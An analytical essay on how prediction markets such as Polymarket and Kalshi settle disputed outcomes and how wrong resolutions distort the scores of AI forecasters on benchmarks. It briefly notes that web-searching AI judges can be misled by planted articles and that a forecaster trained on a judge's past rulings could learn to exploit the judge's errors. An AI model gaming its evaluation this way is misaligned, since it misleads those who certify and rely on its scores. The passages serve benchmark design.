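Trading volume reached $242 million, more than 57 per cent of it in the six days after the market should have closed. By then nothing Zelenskyy wore could affect the outcome, so the late bettors were betting on how the vote would go. The Defiant noted that the ten largest UMA voters held about 30 per cent of the tokens cast in an average vote, but said nobody had proved manipulation. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, called the accusations meritless. Traders had made the same accusation when the first proposed outcome was Yes, which suggests that complaints from the losing side are poor evidence of a bad ruling. The Defiant's view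 was that a vague question with so much money on it was bound to anger the losers.

### Strategy's 32 bitcoins

The company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is known for accumulating Bitcoin and almost never selling it. The Polymarket contract "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" had a cutoff of 11:59 p.m. Eastern time that day. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May, at an average of $77,135 each. It was the company's first sale since 2022.

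The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) describes a dispute over whether a sale in May also had to become public in May. Both sides agreed that Strategy sold bitcoin before the cutoff. Yes bettors read the market's title literally and pointed to the company's own filing, which gave the dates of the sale. The case for No was that no company statement, blockchain record or consensus of reporting had confirmed a sale by the deadline. Polymarket took that side in a bulletin to voters, which stated, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify."

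After proposals to resolve the question as No were challenged twice, it went to a vote. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6 per cent of voting power supported No. The voters had read the bulletin first and, as in the Trump–Xi market, each knew what the others had been told. Their near-unanimity is therefore weak evidence that they would have reached the same reading independently.

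The No reading has some merit, because markets need to close and a rule that accepts later disclosures must limit how late they can be. Versions of the same contract ending on 30 June and 31 December resolved Yes without dispute, which is consistent with both readings. The weakness of the No reading is that the bulletin came after people had bet. If the original rules did not already require confirmation by the deadline, Polymarket added a condition to existing bets. Some of the traders sued Polymarket in July.

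Before the vote, Yes was trading at 12 cents although the company had already confirmed the sale. Traders were pricing the voters' likely decision, so a benchmark that recorded this price as the crowd's probability of a May sale would have been badly wrong.

Liu and colleagues class the suit and Strategy disputes as ambiguous and treat only the mineral deal as a failure of settlement. This seems right for the suit but a little lenient for Strategy, because the ordinary meaning of that question's title favours Yes. A certifier can correct the mineral deal to No. It should remove the suit question from the record, because that question has no correct answer. The Strategy question is usable only if the forecaster knew that a sale also had to be confirmed by the deadline.

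### Voters with money on the result

UMA's rules don't stop people from voting on disputes they have bet on. Osipovich and Kessler (2026) investigated this for the Wall Street Journal in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* by matching blockchain records with Polymarket data. Chepkova (2026) summarises their results in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. At least 60 per cent of active UMA voters were directly linked to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

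Having a Polymarket account isn't in itself a conflict of interest, so the one in five is the more relevant figure. Devor found a higher rate. In a random sample of 50 markets settled by UMA vote over four months, 36 (72 per cent) had voters with active bets on the result, and in every case they voted the way they had bet. The gap between the two rates is too wide for chance alone to explain. The two investigations probably differed in how they linked wallets to accounts or in the period they covered, so the true rate is uncertain.

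Sincere voting could also produce the perfect match between bets and votes, since someone who thinks the answer is Yes will tend to buy Yes and vote Yes. Lambur replied to Barron's that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". If so, those 36 rulings would have been the same without those votes. But the reply doesn't cover the influence a large holder has on other people's votes, for example by announcing a position on Discord.

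Polymarket replied that the penalty for incorrect votes discourages people from voting against a verifiable outcome, whatever else they own. But a bet of a few thousand dollars would outweigh the penalty, even for a voter with a tenth of the tokens in an average vote. On The Defiant's figures for mid-2025, an average vote involved about 22 million tokens, so that voter would hold about 2.2 million. At the May 2026 price of 51 cents a token, the stake would be worth about $1.1 million, and losing a vote would cost about $1,100.

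A better defence of voters who bet came from one of them, known as Scout, who lost a committee position at UMA.rocks, a start-up that votes on behalf of many small holders, after allegations of manipulation. Scout denied wrongdoing but admitted to regularly voting on markets while holding positions in them. *Strange Judges* (ReadOn, 2026) puts UMA.rocks at about 8 per cent of votes in recent disputes. It also reports Scout's argument that voters without a stake spend "five minutes max" on research, which is easy to believe given hundreds of disputes a month. But a bettor is motivated to find evidence for one side, so the extra research doesn't necessarily produce a better ruling.

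### How many markets end in a dispute

Polymarket also replies that disputes are rare. It told Barron's that 0.21 per cent of its markets had triggered a UMA vote in the previous twelve months. An independent study, *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found a similar rate of about 0.2 per cent, with 4,334 disputes against 2,123,464 proposals in Polymarket's records from October 2020 to the start of September 2026.

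Many of those disputes were harmless. Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. The ruling was "too early" in 1,792 of them (54 per cent), Yes in 823, No in 640 and "unknown" in 68. A premature proposal is usually a simple error, like naming the winner of a match five minutes before the end, and the vote corrects it. Some of the "too early" rulings may also be first-round votes that the software disregarded.

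However, the count of markets understates the problem because disputes are concentrated in large ones. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, summarising a Bloomberg analysis, reports that UMA settled 230 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. Those 230 had more than $1 billion in trading volume. ReadOn gives Polymarket's total volume for the first quarter as $26.2 billion, or about $8.7 billion a month. If April was similar, disputed contracts accounted for roughly a tenth of the volume. This comparison is rough, since a contract's volume can build up over many months and a dispute attracts further bets, but the share is still far above 0.2 per cent.

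How often UMA votes decide questions in an AI forecaster's record depends on what those questions are about. Football results would hardly ever go to a vote. Questions about wars, negotiations and what public figures said or did are much more likely to, and they are also the ones a ministry or newspaper would most want a forecaster to answer.

### What restricting proposers changed

In August 2025, UMA tried to reduce disputes by limiting who could make proposals. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) attributed many wrong proposals to newcomers, some of them urged on by people who then disputed the proposal to collect part of the bond. The governance proposal, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), gave Polymarket control, within limits, over who could propose an answer, the size of the bond and the length of the challenge window.

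The first whitelist had 37 addresses, each with at least 20 proposals in the previous three months and an accuracy rate above 95 per cent. Together they had made 96 per cent of all proposals in that period and were right 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 85.8 per cent for everyone else. By these figures, the other 4 per cent of proposals contained about two thirds of the errors. Being right presumably means matching the final resolution, so a proposer who anticipated a bad ruling would count as accurate.

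Excluding them should therefore have removed most of the errors, and it seems to have done so. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59 per cent and disputes by 68 per cent between August and the first month of enforcement, which began on 5 September. This is a simple before-and-after comparison over a short period, but the fall in errors is close to what would be expected from the earlier accuracy rates.

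UMA soon loosened the criteria so that markets would get proposals faster, and by November 2025 the list had grown to 177 addresses. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* now requires at least five proposals in six months, with accuracy above 95 per cent. Risk Labs, the foundation behind UMA, manages the list and can depart from these criteria.

The change did not affect the later stages, so anyone can still dispute a proposal, and token holders still have the final vote and can bet on the markets they judge. Experienced proposers make fewer careless mistakes, but they cannot settle what counts as a suit or whether a sale has to be public by the deadline. By mid-May 2026, more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had gone to dispute since January, more than in all of 2025.

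## Choosing who decides: operators, appeal panels and AI judges

UMA lets people vote on outcomes they have bet on, and no higher body can rule that they were wrong. A certifier can avoid both problems by choosing questions that someone other than UMA settles, or by settling the questions itself.

| Who decides | What it can settle | Cost per question | Who could corrupt it | Remedy for an error |
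|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic data feed | Prices, scores, official statistics | Almost nothing | Anyone who can alter the source data | Usually none after settlement |
| Platform operator | Most questions with a named source | Staff time on every question | Staff, directors or owners | The operator's own review |
| Non-betting committee | Most questions, including some that need judgement | Expert time on every question | Members, or whoever appoints them | A new ruling or an annulment |
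| Vote with an appeal tier | Questions that public evidence clearly answers | Typically a few dollars to a few hundred, plus occasional reviews | The appeal tier, or the voters if nobody appeals | False voters lose their deposits |
| AI judge | Questions with good evidence online | Cents | Whoever runs the model or can plant web pages | None unless a person checks |

### Data feeds and operators

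A data feed suits questions about a number that is already published. Software reads the number at a fixed time and compares it with the question's threshold, so nobody has to interpret evidence. But a feed passes on any problem with its source. For example, Chainlink's feed correctly reported Bitcoin prices while traders were pushing them.

Rahman and colleagues also describe markets that settle automatically once one side has traded above a threshold, such as 99 cents, for long enough. A trader holding the losing side could sell it between his own accounts above that price until the rule takes effect. Even without manipulation, this rule is no use for a credential, because it scores forecasters against traders' opinions.

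An operator can settle a much wider range of questions. Kalshi is a prediction market that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates as an exchange. Kalshi's staff determine every outcome from sources named in the contract. Its *ENTITYOUTCOME*, a template for sports contracts, ranks those sources from the sport's governing body down to broadcasters and news agencies, and excludes any revision made after the contract expires. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, a decision takes from one hour to more than twelve, depending mostly on when the source supplies its data.

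Disputed cases can go to Kalshi's Outcome Review Committee. Under the rulebook as of January 2025, the committee has three members, at least two of them public directors, who have no material ties to the exchange. Members may not vote on matters in which they have an interest, a rule that UMA lacks. But two members can form a quorum, so an attacker would not have to corrupt many people. A trading firm with the same parent company as Kalshi also trades on the exchange, and at least one Kalshi employee sits on both companies' boards. The rulebook bars that firm from private information about settlement, but outsiders cannot easily check whether this rule works.

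A trader who thinks Kalshi got an outcome wrong has little recourse. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* notes that there is no independent appeal and no ombudsman, and quotes a trader whose only option after a wrongly resolved Oscars market was to "yell at them in discord". The CFTC can intervene. In July 2026 Kalshi adopted an emergency rule that would have forcibly liquidated some completed trades, and the CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended it. But that order did not review a ruling on an outcome.

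Some Kalshi contracts settle at a price instead of Yes or No. If a golfer withdraws before teeing off, Kalshi uses a "last fair price" that it sets itself. A market about Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had about $21.7 million in trading volume, and Kalshi settled it at the last price before he died. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that a rule change in March 2026 also lets the committee set a fair value in such cases. A benchmark should drop these questions. If a contract settled at 40 cents, a forecast of 90 per cent would get a Brier score of (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25, which only measures how far the forecast was from the market price.

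An operator may also change the terms. Kalshi's *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025) amended contracts that the exchange had already certified. A certifier that relies on an operator should save the terms that applied when the forecaster answered and check the ruling against them.

### A committee that takes no bets

Metaculus takes no bets, so nobody gains a payout from its rulings. Its staff resolve most questions, and it can appoint a small council to resolve any that need judgement. It can also annul a question or correct a wrong resolution, which is much easier than on a prediction market because nobody has to return any money.

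Metaculus staff can still have an interest in the result, because Metaculus enters its own bots in tournaments it resolves. A certifier can reduce this problem by appointing panel members who work for none of the forecasters and hiding the forecasts from them until they have ruled. For some subjects, it could use an outside body. Rahman and colleagues mention an experiment in which the Associated Press published US election results on a blockchain, where a market could read them directly.

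The main cost is labour. If three people each spent 20 minutes per question on 300 questions, the total would be 300 hours. A certifier can afford that, but a platform with thousands of open markets needs a cheaper method.

### Making a false ruling cost more than it earns

In November 2026 Liu and colleagues, most of them at Yale and Duke, published a design for such platforms. Proposals and challenges work much as they do at UMA, but a challenged market goes to a vote only once voters have committed enough stake to it. The vote fixes the payout at once, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked for a period during which anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted second tier. If that tier finds the ruling false, the voters who supported the ruling lose their stake, which goes towards compensating the traders they cheated.

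The amount of stake needed follows from the attacker's possible profit. Let π be the most that anyone could gain from a false outcome, α the share of the vote needed to control the result, and W the total stake committed. An attacker needs at least αW of stake and loses it if the second tier overrules the vote. The attack cannot make a profit if

αW ≥ π, or equivalently W ≥ π/α.

Liu and colleagues estimate π from the market's open interest and use UMA's 65 per cent threshold for α. A market with $650,000 of open interest therefore needs $1 million of stake. An attacker who bought the losing side for almost nothing could gain $650,000 but would forfeit at least that much stake. If voters had committed only $400,000, the attacker could control the vote with $260,000 and, after forfeiting it, make a profit of $390,000. But under UMA's present rules a successful attacker forfeits nothing, because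 UMA does not penalise votes for the winning side.

The same stake can support several markets, but the second tier can confiscate it only once. The design therefore divides each market's requirement among its voters in proportion to their stake, and delays markets if any voter's shares add up to more than their stake. A voter with $1 million staked could be the sole backer of one market that requires $600,000, but not of two at the same time.

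Voters also need a reason to read the evidence. The design divides a fixed reward for each market among the voters in proportion to stake, so a voter takes part if their share covers their cost of checking the evidence. To set the reward, the software ranks voters by their cost of checking per dollar of stake. It then goes down the list, skipping anyone whose share would be too small, and looks for the smallest reward that attracts enough stake.

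A fixed reward can be much cheaper than paying a set rate per dollar staked. In one of the paper's examples, a market needs $10 of stake. Voter A has $100 and a checking cost of 90 cents, while voter B has $1,000 and a checking cost of $5. The lowest rate that attracts anyone is half a cent per dollar, which brings in B and costs $5. A fixed reward of $1 brings in only A. B stays out because its share of the reward would be 91 cents, less than its $5 cost.

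Liu and colleagues tested the design on 3,029 Polymarket markets that someone had challenged before June 2026, using the stakes UMA's voters held at the time. They assumed average checking costs of 20 cents for a voter using AI, $1 for about five minutes of human work, or $4 for about twenty minutes. For 99 per cent of the markets that the system could admit, the required reward was at most about $20 at the lowest cost, $120 at the middle one and $480 at the highest. One forfeited UMA bond of $750 would cover any of these rewards. Settling several markets together by a more cautious method raised the 99th percentile to about $4,000 per batch at the highest checking cost.

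The simulation left out 24 markets because all of UMA's voters together did not have enough stake to secure them. These markets most need protection, and under the design they would go straight to the second tier. The required reward rises in proportion to the assumed checking costs, because doubling both the costs and the reward leaves each voter's decision unchanged. If a question took $200 of an expert's time instead of $4, the $480 figure would rise to about $24,000. Rewards are low partly because one or a few large voters can often supply enough stake, so a single person may make the ruling.

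The security proof rests on strong assumptions. Every disputed question must have a definite answer, which excludes cases like Zelenskyy's suit, and a voter who makes the effort to check must learn that answer. Someone must appeal every false ruling before the stake unlocks, which happens after 48 hours in the simulation. The second tier must then rule correctly, but Liu and colleagues do not specify who would sit on it. If attackers can bribe the second tier for less than π, the stake will not deter them. Open interest can also understate π because it omits the value of a better track record to a forecaster's seller.

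Rahman and colleagues suggest another kind of appeal, with a larger panel and higher bonds at each stage. This design makes corruption more expensive only when a dispute persists. It would add little protection if the larger panels came from the same few token holders. Rahman and colleagues report that 13 wallets hold more than 65 per cent of UMA's votes.

Under the Yale and Duke design, even a successful appeal does not reverse the payout. A certifier that uses such a market should record the second tier's ruling, not the one that determined the payout. If it has only a few hundred questions, it would do better to skip the vote and let a trusted committee decide.

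### How accurate AI judges are

An AI judge could save that committee much of its work. Its task is easier than a forecaster's because it only has to find out what has already happened. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, May 2026), a Yale thesis, tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and a small OpenAI model on 1,189 Kalshi questions that closed after 1 May 2025. For each question, all three models received the same search results, up to ten sources published no later than a day after the resolution date. Each model answered Yes or No and stated its confidence.

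Individually, the models agreed with Kalshi's rulings on 81.2 to 82.4 per cent of questions. Always answering No would have scored 59 per cent. A simple majority vote reached 82.9 per cent and a vote weighted by confidence 83.4 per cent. The weighted vote beat the best single model by only 12 questions. Results varied far more by subject, as the table shows for subjects with at least 20 questions. ("Mentions" questions ask whether someone will say a particular word.)

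| Subject | Questions | Weighted vote correct | Best single model correct | Models disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 13.3% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% | 92.2% | 13.0% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% | 95.0% | 13.8% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 11.7% |
| World | 29 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Mentions | 52 | 80.8% | 76.9% | 19.2% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
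| Climate and weather | 27 | 70.4% | 77.8% | 25.9% |
| Economics | 21 | 66.7% | 57.1% | 28.6% |
| Crypto | 59 | 66.1% | 67.8% | 18.6% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% | 62.0% | 20.0% |

Kota also ran a version in which the models read each other's reasoning and could change their answers. Accuracy was only 76.1 per cent, which Kota attributes to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. But the models made only 88 changes, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, and that net loss of two cannot explain a loss of about 80 questions. The first answers in that run must already have been worse, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether debate helps.

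When the three models split, the majority was right only 57.8 per cent of the time. When all three agreed and their average confidence was above the median, they were right 97.9 per cent of the time. These 563 questions made up 47 per cent of the set. Kota proposes settling such questions automatically and sending the rest to people. This would roughly halve a committee's work, although Kota tested the rule on the same data used to devise it. Agreement alone is a much weaker safeguard, because more than half of the majority vote's errors (about 114 of 203) came on questions where all three models agreed.

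Kota also cites earlier single-model systems. In 2025 Chainlink Labs tested GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket questions and reported 89.3 per cent accuracy overall, with 99.7 per cent on sports, 85.0 on cryptocurrency and 84.3 on politics. Each market had more than $100,000 in trading volume, so there was probably plenty of news about it, and the model may have seen some of the answers in training. UMA's own bot cost about half a cent per question. Kota gives its accuracy as about 90 per cent in one place and 78 per cent in another, so neither figure is very useful.

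All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Current ones would probably reason better, but better reasoning does not supply missing evidence. One of Kota's questions was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 during a period that had already ended. It had, but the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models answered No. The judges could not answer "not enough evidence", an option a certifier should offer. A judge that searches the open web can also be misled by planted articles, and adding more models does not help if they all read the same fake article.

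### When the judge shares the forecaster's mistakes

Random errors by a judge usually make a good forecaster look worse, but a judge that makes the same errors as the forecaster can make it look better. Another of Kota's questions asked whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album, meaning the word in the lyrics. One model took it to mean a performer called Star and answered No, although the correct answer was Yes. A forecaster built on that model could misread the question in the same way months earlier and give Yes a very low probability. If the same model then judged the outcome, it would record a No, and the mistaken forecast would receive a good score.

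Suppose a forecaster gives 90 per cent to its preferred answer on each of 100 questions and is right on 80. Its true Brier score is 0.17. An AI judge also rules correctly on 80 of the questions, but 15 of its 20 errors are on questions the forecaster got wrong.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster right | 75, scored as right | 5, scored as wrong |
| Forecaster wrong | 5, scored as wrong | 15, scored as right |

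The record now shows 90 correct answers, and the Brier score improves to 0.09. The forecaster also appears perfectly calibrated, since it gave a probability of 90 per cent each time and was marked right 90 per cent of the time. If the judge's errors had been unrelated to the forecaster's, the record would have shown 68 correct answers and a score of 0.27.

The effect can reverse a ranking. A rival that gave 90 per cent to the correct answer on all 100 questions should score 0.01. The judge would wrongly mark 20 of those answers as incorrect, raising the rival's score to 0.17, and the worse forecaster would easily beat it.

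In this example, the judge inflates the score whenever more than half of its errors fall on questions the forecaster also got wrong. That much overlap is plausible, since in Kota's study Llama was wrong on 77 per cent of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong. But both of those models were judging from the same evidence. A forecaster works before the event, so it may share fewer errors with a judge.

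The judge and the forecaster should at least use different underlying models, so companies that sell forecasters have to disclose which models they use. Kota's three models came from three companies and still made many of the same mistakes, so the judge should also work from different evidence than the forecaster, preferably the resolution source named in the question, and people should settle the meaning of unclear wording before anyone forecasts.

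The judge should not see the forecasts or any market price. UMA's bot compares its answers with live Polymarket prices as a quality check. That may catch some errors, but a judge that did this would favour forecasters that copy the market. Developers should not train a forecaster on the judge's past rulings, since the forecaster could learn to predict the judge's mistakes.

Finally, people who have not seen the forecasts should check a random sample of the judge's rulings, including the unanimous and confident ones. The certifier can then count how many errors turned a wrong forecast into a right one and how many did the reverse. In the example above, a large sample would show about three errors that helped the forecaster for each one that hurt it, which would clearly indicate that the judge is inflating the score.

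## Working out how much wrong outcomes distort a score

After counting the errors in a set of resolutions, a certifier still has to work out how much they distort the scores. One wrong outcome among 500 can be harmless or reverse a ranking. The effect depends on how confident the forecasts were, how the benchmark scores them, and whether the errors were random.

### How a wrong outcome gets into a benchmark

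ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scores each resolved market question against the platform's own ruling. If UMA's voters rule wrongly on a Polymarket question, the benchmark therefore scores forecasts against the wrong outcome.

Polymarket supplied 915 of the 2,060 market questions in the benchmark's question bank in 2024. The benchmark's software favours heavily traded markets because their questions tend to be better. Disputes are concentrated in large markets, so the dispute rate among the selected Polymarket questions is probably higher than Polymarket's overall rate of about 0.2 per cent.

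In the original design, ForecastBench scored unresolved market questions against the previous day's price. This could badly distort scores during a dispute. For example, Yes was at 12 cents before the Strategy vote, so a forecast of 95 per cent would have received an interim penalty of (0.95 − 0.12)² = 0.69. The current leaderboard seems to count only resolved questions, since Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published market score from the 57 of their 90 market questions that had resolved.

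ForecastBench resolves questions built from data series to the latest available figures, so a score can change when an agency corrects its data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes one template that asks whether the daily average temperature at a French weather station will be higher on one date than on another. Brief tampering would hardly matter there because the question uses a daily average.

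Other trackers copy Metaculus's resolutions. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which covers forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, labels each question with the date Metaculus recorded a resolution or annulment. This is good practice because platforms sometimes reverse resolutions. Manifold's moderators, for example, can do so if the question's creator made a mistake or resolved it too early. A certifier should therefore keep dated copies of imported outcomes and check them again before publishing a score.

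In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at FutureSearch to write and resolve 1,499 questions, then paid an expert to check 100 of them. Four resolutions were wrong, of which two had Yes and No reversed and two should have been annulments. From this small sample, they estimate an error rate for automated resolutions of 4.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 9.8. The calculations below assume that 2 per cent of outcomes are reversed, as in that sample.

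### Random errors

Suppose that an event has probability q and that the record reverses a fraction e of outcomes at random. The record will show Yes with probability

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q + e(1 − 2q).

If q is 0.95 and e is 0.02, this comes to 0.932. A forecaster then gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 93.2 per cent, even though the event has a 95 per cent chance. The score is still proper for predicting the recorded outcome, but not for predicting the event itself. The incentive to report 93.2 per cent instead of 95 is weak, because a forecaster who reports 95 per cent expects to lose only (0.95 − 0.932)² ≈ 0.0003 per question.

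Errors still add to the penalties. If a forecast was a distance d from the true outcome, reversing the outcome makes the distance 1 − d, and the Brier penalty rises by

(1 − d)² − d² = 1 − 2d.

If a forecaster gave 95 per cent to an event that happened, wrongly recording it as a No raises the squared-error penalty by 0.90, from 0.0025 to 0.9025. For a forecast of 60 per cent, the same mistake raises it by only 0.20, from 0.16 to 0.36.

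When two forecasters answer the same question, a wrong outcome changes both their scores, so its effect on the gap between them depends on how far apart their forecasts were. If they gave probabilities a and b, reversing the outcome changes the difference between their Brier penalties by 2(a − b). A large benchmark with clear gaps between forecasters can therefore contain some errors without its ranking changing. On the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 had 0.149. Over about 1,500 questions, this gives Gemini 3 Pro a lead of roughly 22 points in total penalties. If the two models' forecasts differed by 20 percentage points on the affected questions, each error could shift the comparison by 0.40 points. It would take about 56 errors, all against Gemini 3 Pro, to erase its lead. An error rate of 2 per cent would produce about 30,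 and some of those would favour Gemini 3 Pro.

### One error on the ForecastBench index

The gaps at the top of ForecastBench are much smaller. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the formula for the index that Harford describes:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

The Forecasting Research Institute originally wrote that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index measures the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards extreme forecasts. The institute conceded the mistake, which does not affect the ranking because a lower Brier score always gives a higher index.

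The superforecasters' index of 68.9 in October corresponds to a Brier score of 0.0967. Suppose they had answered 500 equally weighted questions, and one event to which they had given a 95 per cent probability happened but was recorded as not happening. Their Brier score would rise by 0.90/500 = 0.0018, and their index would fall to about 68.6. The AI systems answered different questions, so the error would not lower their scores, and the best of them, at 68.8, would move into first place. The two scores would still be statistically indistinguishable.

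Wrong outcomes distort scores less evenly under ForecastBench's actual calculation. On its tournament leaderboard, according to Dominus, the adjustment for difficulty subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. If the forecast is f and the market price is m, reversing the outcome changes the adjusted score by 2(f − m). Suppose a forecaster said 95 per cent when the market said 80, and the event happened. The adjusted score should be 0.0025 − 0.04 = −0.0375, which means the forecaster beat the market. If the outcome is wrongly recorded as No, the score becomes 0.9025 − 0.64 = 0.2625.

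With this adjustment, a forecaster who copied the market price scores zero whether the recorded outcome is right or wrong. Wrong outcomes lower the scores of forecasters who disagreed with the market and were right.

Each error can also count heavily. The two halves of the benchmark have equal weight, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions make up half of their overall score. If the example above were one of those 57, it would add 0.30/57 = 0.0053 to their adjusted market score. On the August figures, that would lower their market index from 75.6 to 74.5 and their overall index by about half a point.

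### Why logarithmic scores suffer more

The table shows the damage from reversing one outcome, depending on the probability that the forecaster gave to what really happened.

| Probability given to the true outcome | Added Brier penalty | Added logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

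As a forecast approaches certainty, the Brier penalty for a wrong outcome approaches a fixed maximum, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, which would limit the damage from one wrong outcome to 6.91 under a logarithmic score that uses natural logarithms.

This difference can determine which of two forecasters scores better. Suppose every event is certain to happen, and one forecaster says 99.9 per cent each time while another says 95. The more confident forecaster is closer to the truth. With 2 per cent of outcomes reversed, it still has the better expected Brier score, 0.0200 against 0.0205, but its expected logarithmic penalty is worse, 0.139 against 0.110.

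Paleka and colleagues calculate how much a forecaster could gain under the logarithmic score by avoiding extreme probabilities. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An honest forecaster then expects a penalty of ½ + e. One who never reports a probability below t or above 1 − t expects

½ + e − t(1 + 2e) − ln(1 − t),

which is lowest when t = 2e/(1 + 2e). With e at 0.02, the best limits are 3.8 and 96.2 per cent, but they save only 0.0008 per question, because few questions in this model are nearly certain. Real question sets can look very different. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100. A certifier that used logarithmic scores on such a set would give forecasters a much stronger reason to hold back.

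### Errors that favour long shots

Bettors who corrupt outcomes prefer cheap contracts, so they try to get unlikely events that didn't happen recorded as having happened. A good forecaster will have confidently and correctly predicted that these events wouldn't happen.

In a set of 400 toss-ups and 100 long shots, a perfect forecaster gives each toss-up a probability of 50 per cent and each long shot its true probability of 5 per cent. If five outcomes are reversed at random, about four will be toss-ups, where the errors don't change this forecaster's Brier score. The fifth will add about 0.0016 to the score on average. If bettors instead reverse five long shots that failed, they add 5 × 0.90/500 = 0.009, more than five times as much.

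A rival might give the same forecasts on the toss-ups but say 20 per cent on every long shot. With an accurate record, the perfect forecaster should lead by 0.0045. The five corrupted outcomes worsen the rival's score by only 0.006, so the lead shrinks to 0.0015.

Manipulation can distort a score severely. In the five-minute Bitcoin contracts in the spring of 2026, a forecaster who gave 95 per cent to every side priced at 90 cents or more would have had an expected Brier score of 0.0115 in normal windows and 0.31 in windows where someone pushed the price against the favourite. A forecaster who always said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. The recorded prices were real, so checking the outcomes against the source would not have restored the first forecaster's score.

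Manipulation also changes which forecast scores best. If an event has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening, and bettors have a 1 per cent chance of faking it when it doesn't, the record will show Yes about 1.5 per cent of the time. The best-scoring forecast will then be about 1.5 per cent, three times the event's true chance.

### Correcting, voiding or giving a range

A certifier can score a doubtful outcome as recorded, correct it, void the question, or report the range of scores that different rulings would give. The three disputed Polymarket questions show how much this choice can matter. Suppose a forecaster gave Yes a 5 per cent chance on the mineral deal, 70 per cent on Zelenskyy's suit and 20 per cent on Strategy's sale, and had a Brier score of 0.100 on 197 other questions.

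| Treatment | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Score all three as recorded (Yes, No, No) | 0.1057 | 67.5 |
| Correct the mineral deal to No and void the other two | 0.0995 | 68.5 |
| Void all three | 0.1000 | 68.4 |
| Correct the mineral deal and allow either answer for the other two | 0.0992–0.1042 | 67.7–68.5 |

Scoring outcomes as recorded leaves the certifier no room for favouritism, but it means knowingly including errors. Correcting an outcome is better when the evidence is clear, as with the mineral deal, provided the certifier publishes the original ruling and the reason for changing it. If the question's wording has no settled meaning, there is nothing to correct, and the certifier has to choose between voiding the question and reporting a range of scores.

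Voiding questions is common. Bosse and colleagues put the share of Metaculus questions that have been voided at about 8 per cent, and estimate that about 4 per cent of their own questions should have been. In their checked sample, all three questions that should have been voided lacked the data needed to resolve them, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped its collection. Voiding that question was reasonable, but it is not neutral if the shutdown also affected what the question was about, because a forecaster that expected the shutdown gets no credit for it.

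Ambiguous outcomes can also distort some forecasters' scores more than others. If a Manifold market's creator will not resolve an unclear case, the platform's moderators void it unless three of them agree on an answer. People seldom argue about a question when nothing has happened, so near-misses and partial successes are probably voided more often. A forecaster that was good at predicting when something would happen could therefore lose more from these voids than one that usually said No.

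Reporting a range keeps such questions in the record. The certifier should calculate a range for the difference between forecasters' scores as well as for each score, because comparing two separate ranges would exaggerate the doubt about who did better. For example, if two forecasters gave the suit market 70 and 60 per cent, changing the ruling would move their penalties in the same direction, by 0.40 and 0.20. The difference between the penalties would change by only 0.20, or 0.001 when averaged over 200 questions.

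### Exclusions chosen after the outcome

Voiding can also inflate a score if someone chooses the questions after seeing the results. Suppose a forecaster gives 90 per cent to its preferred answer on 100 questions and is right on 90. Its Brier score is 0.09 and its index is 70.0. If its seller persuades the certifier to void three of the ten misses, the score becomes

(90 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.81)/97 = 0.068,

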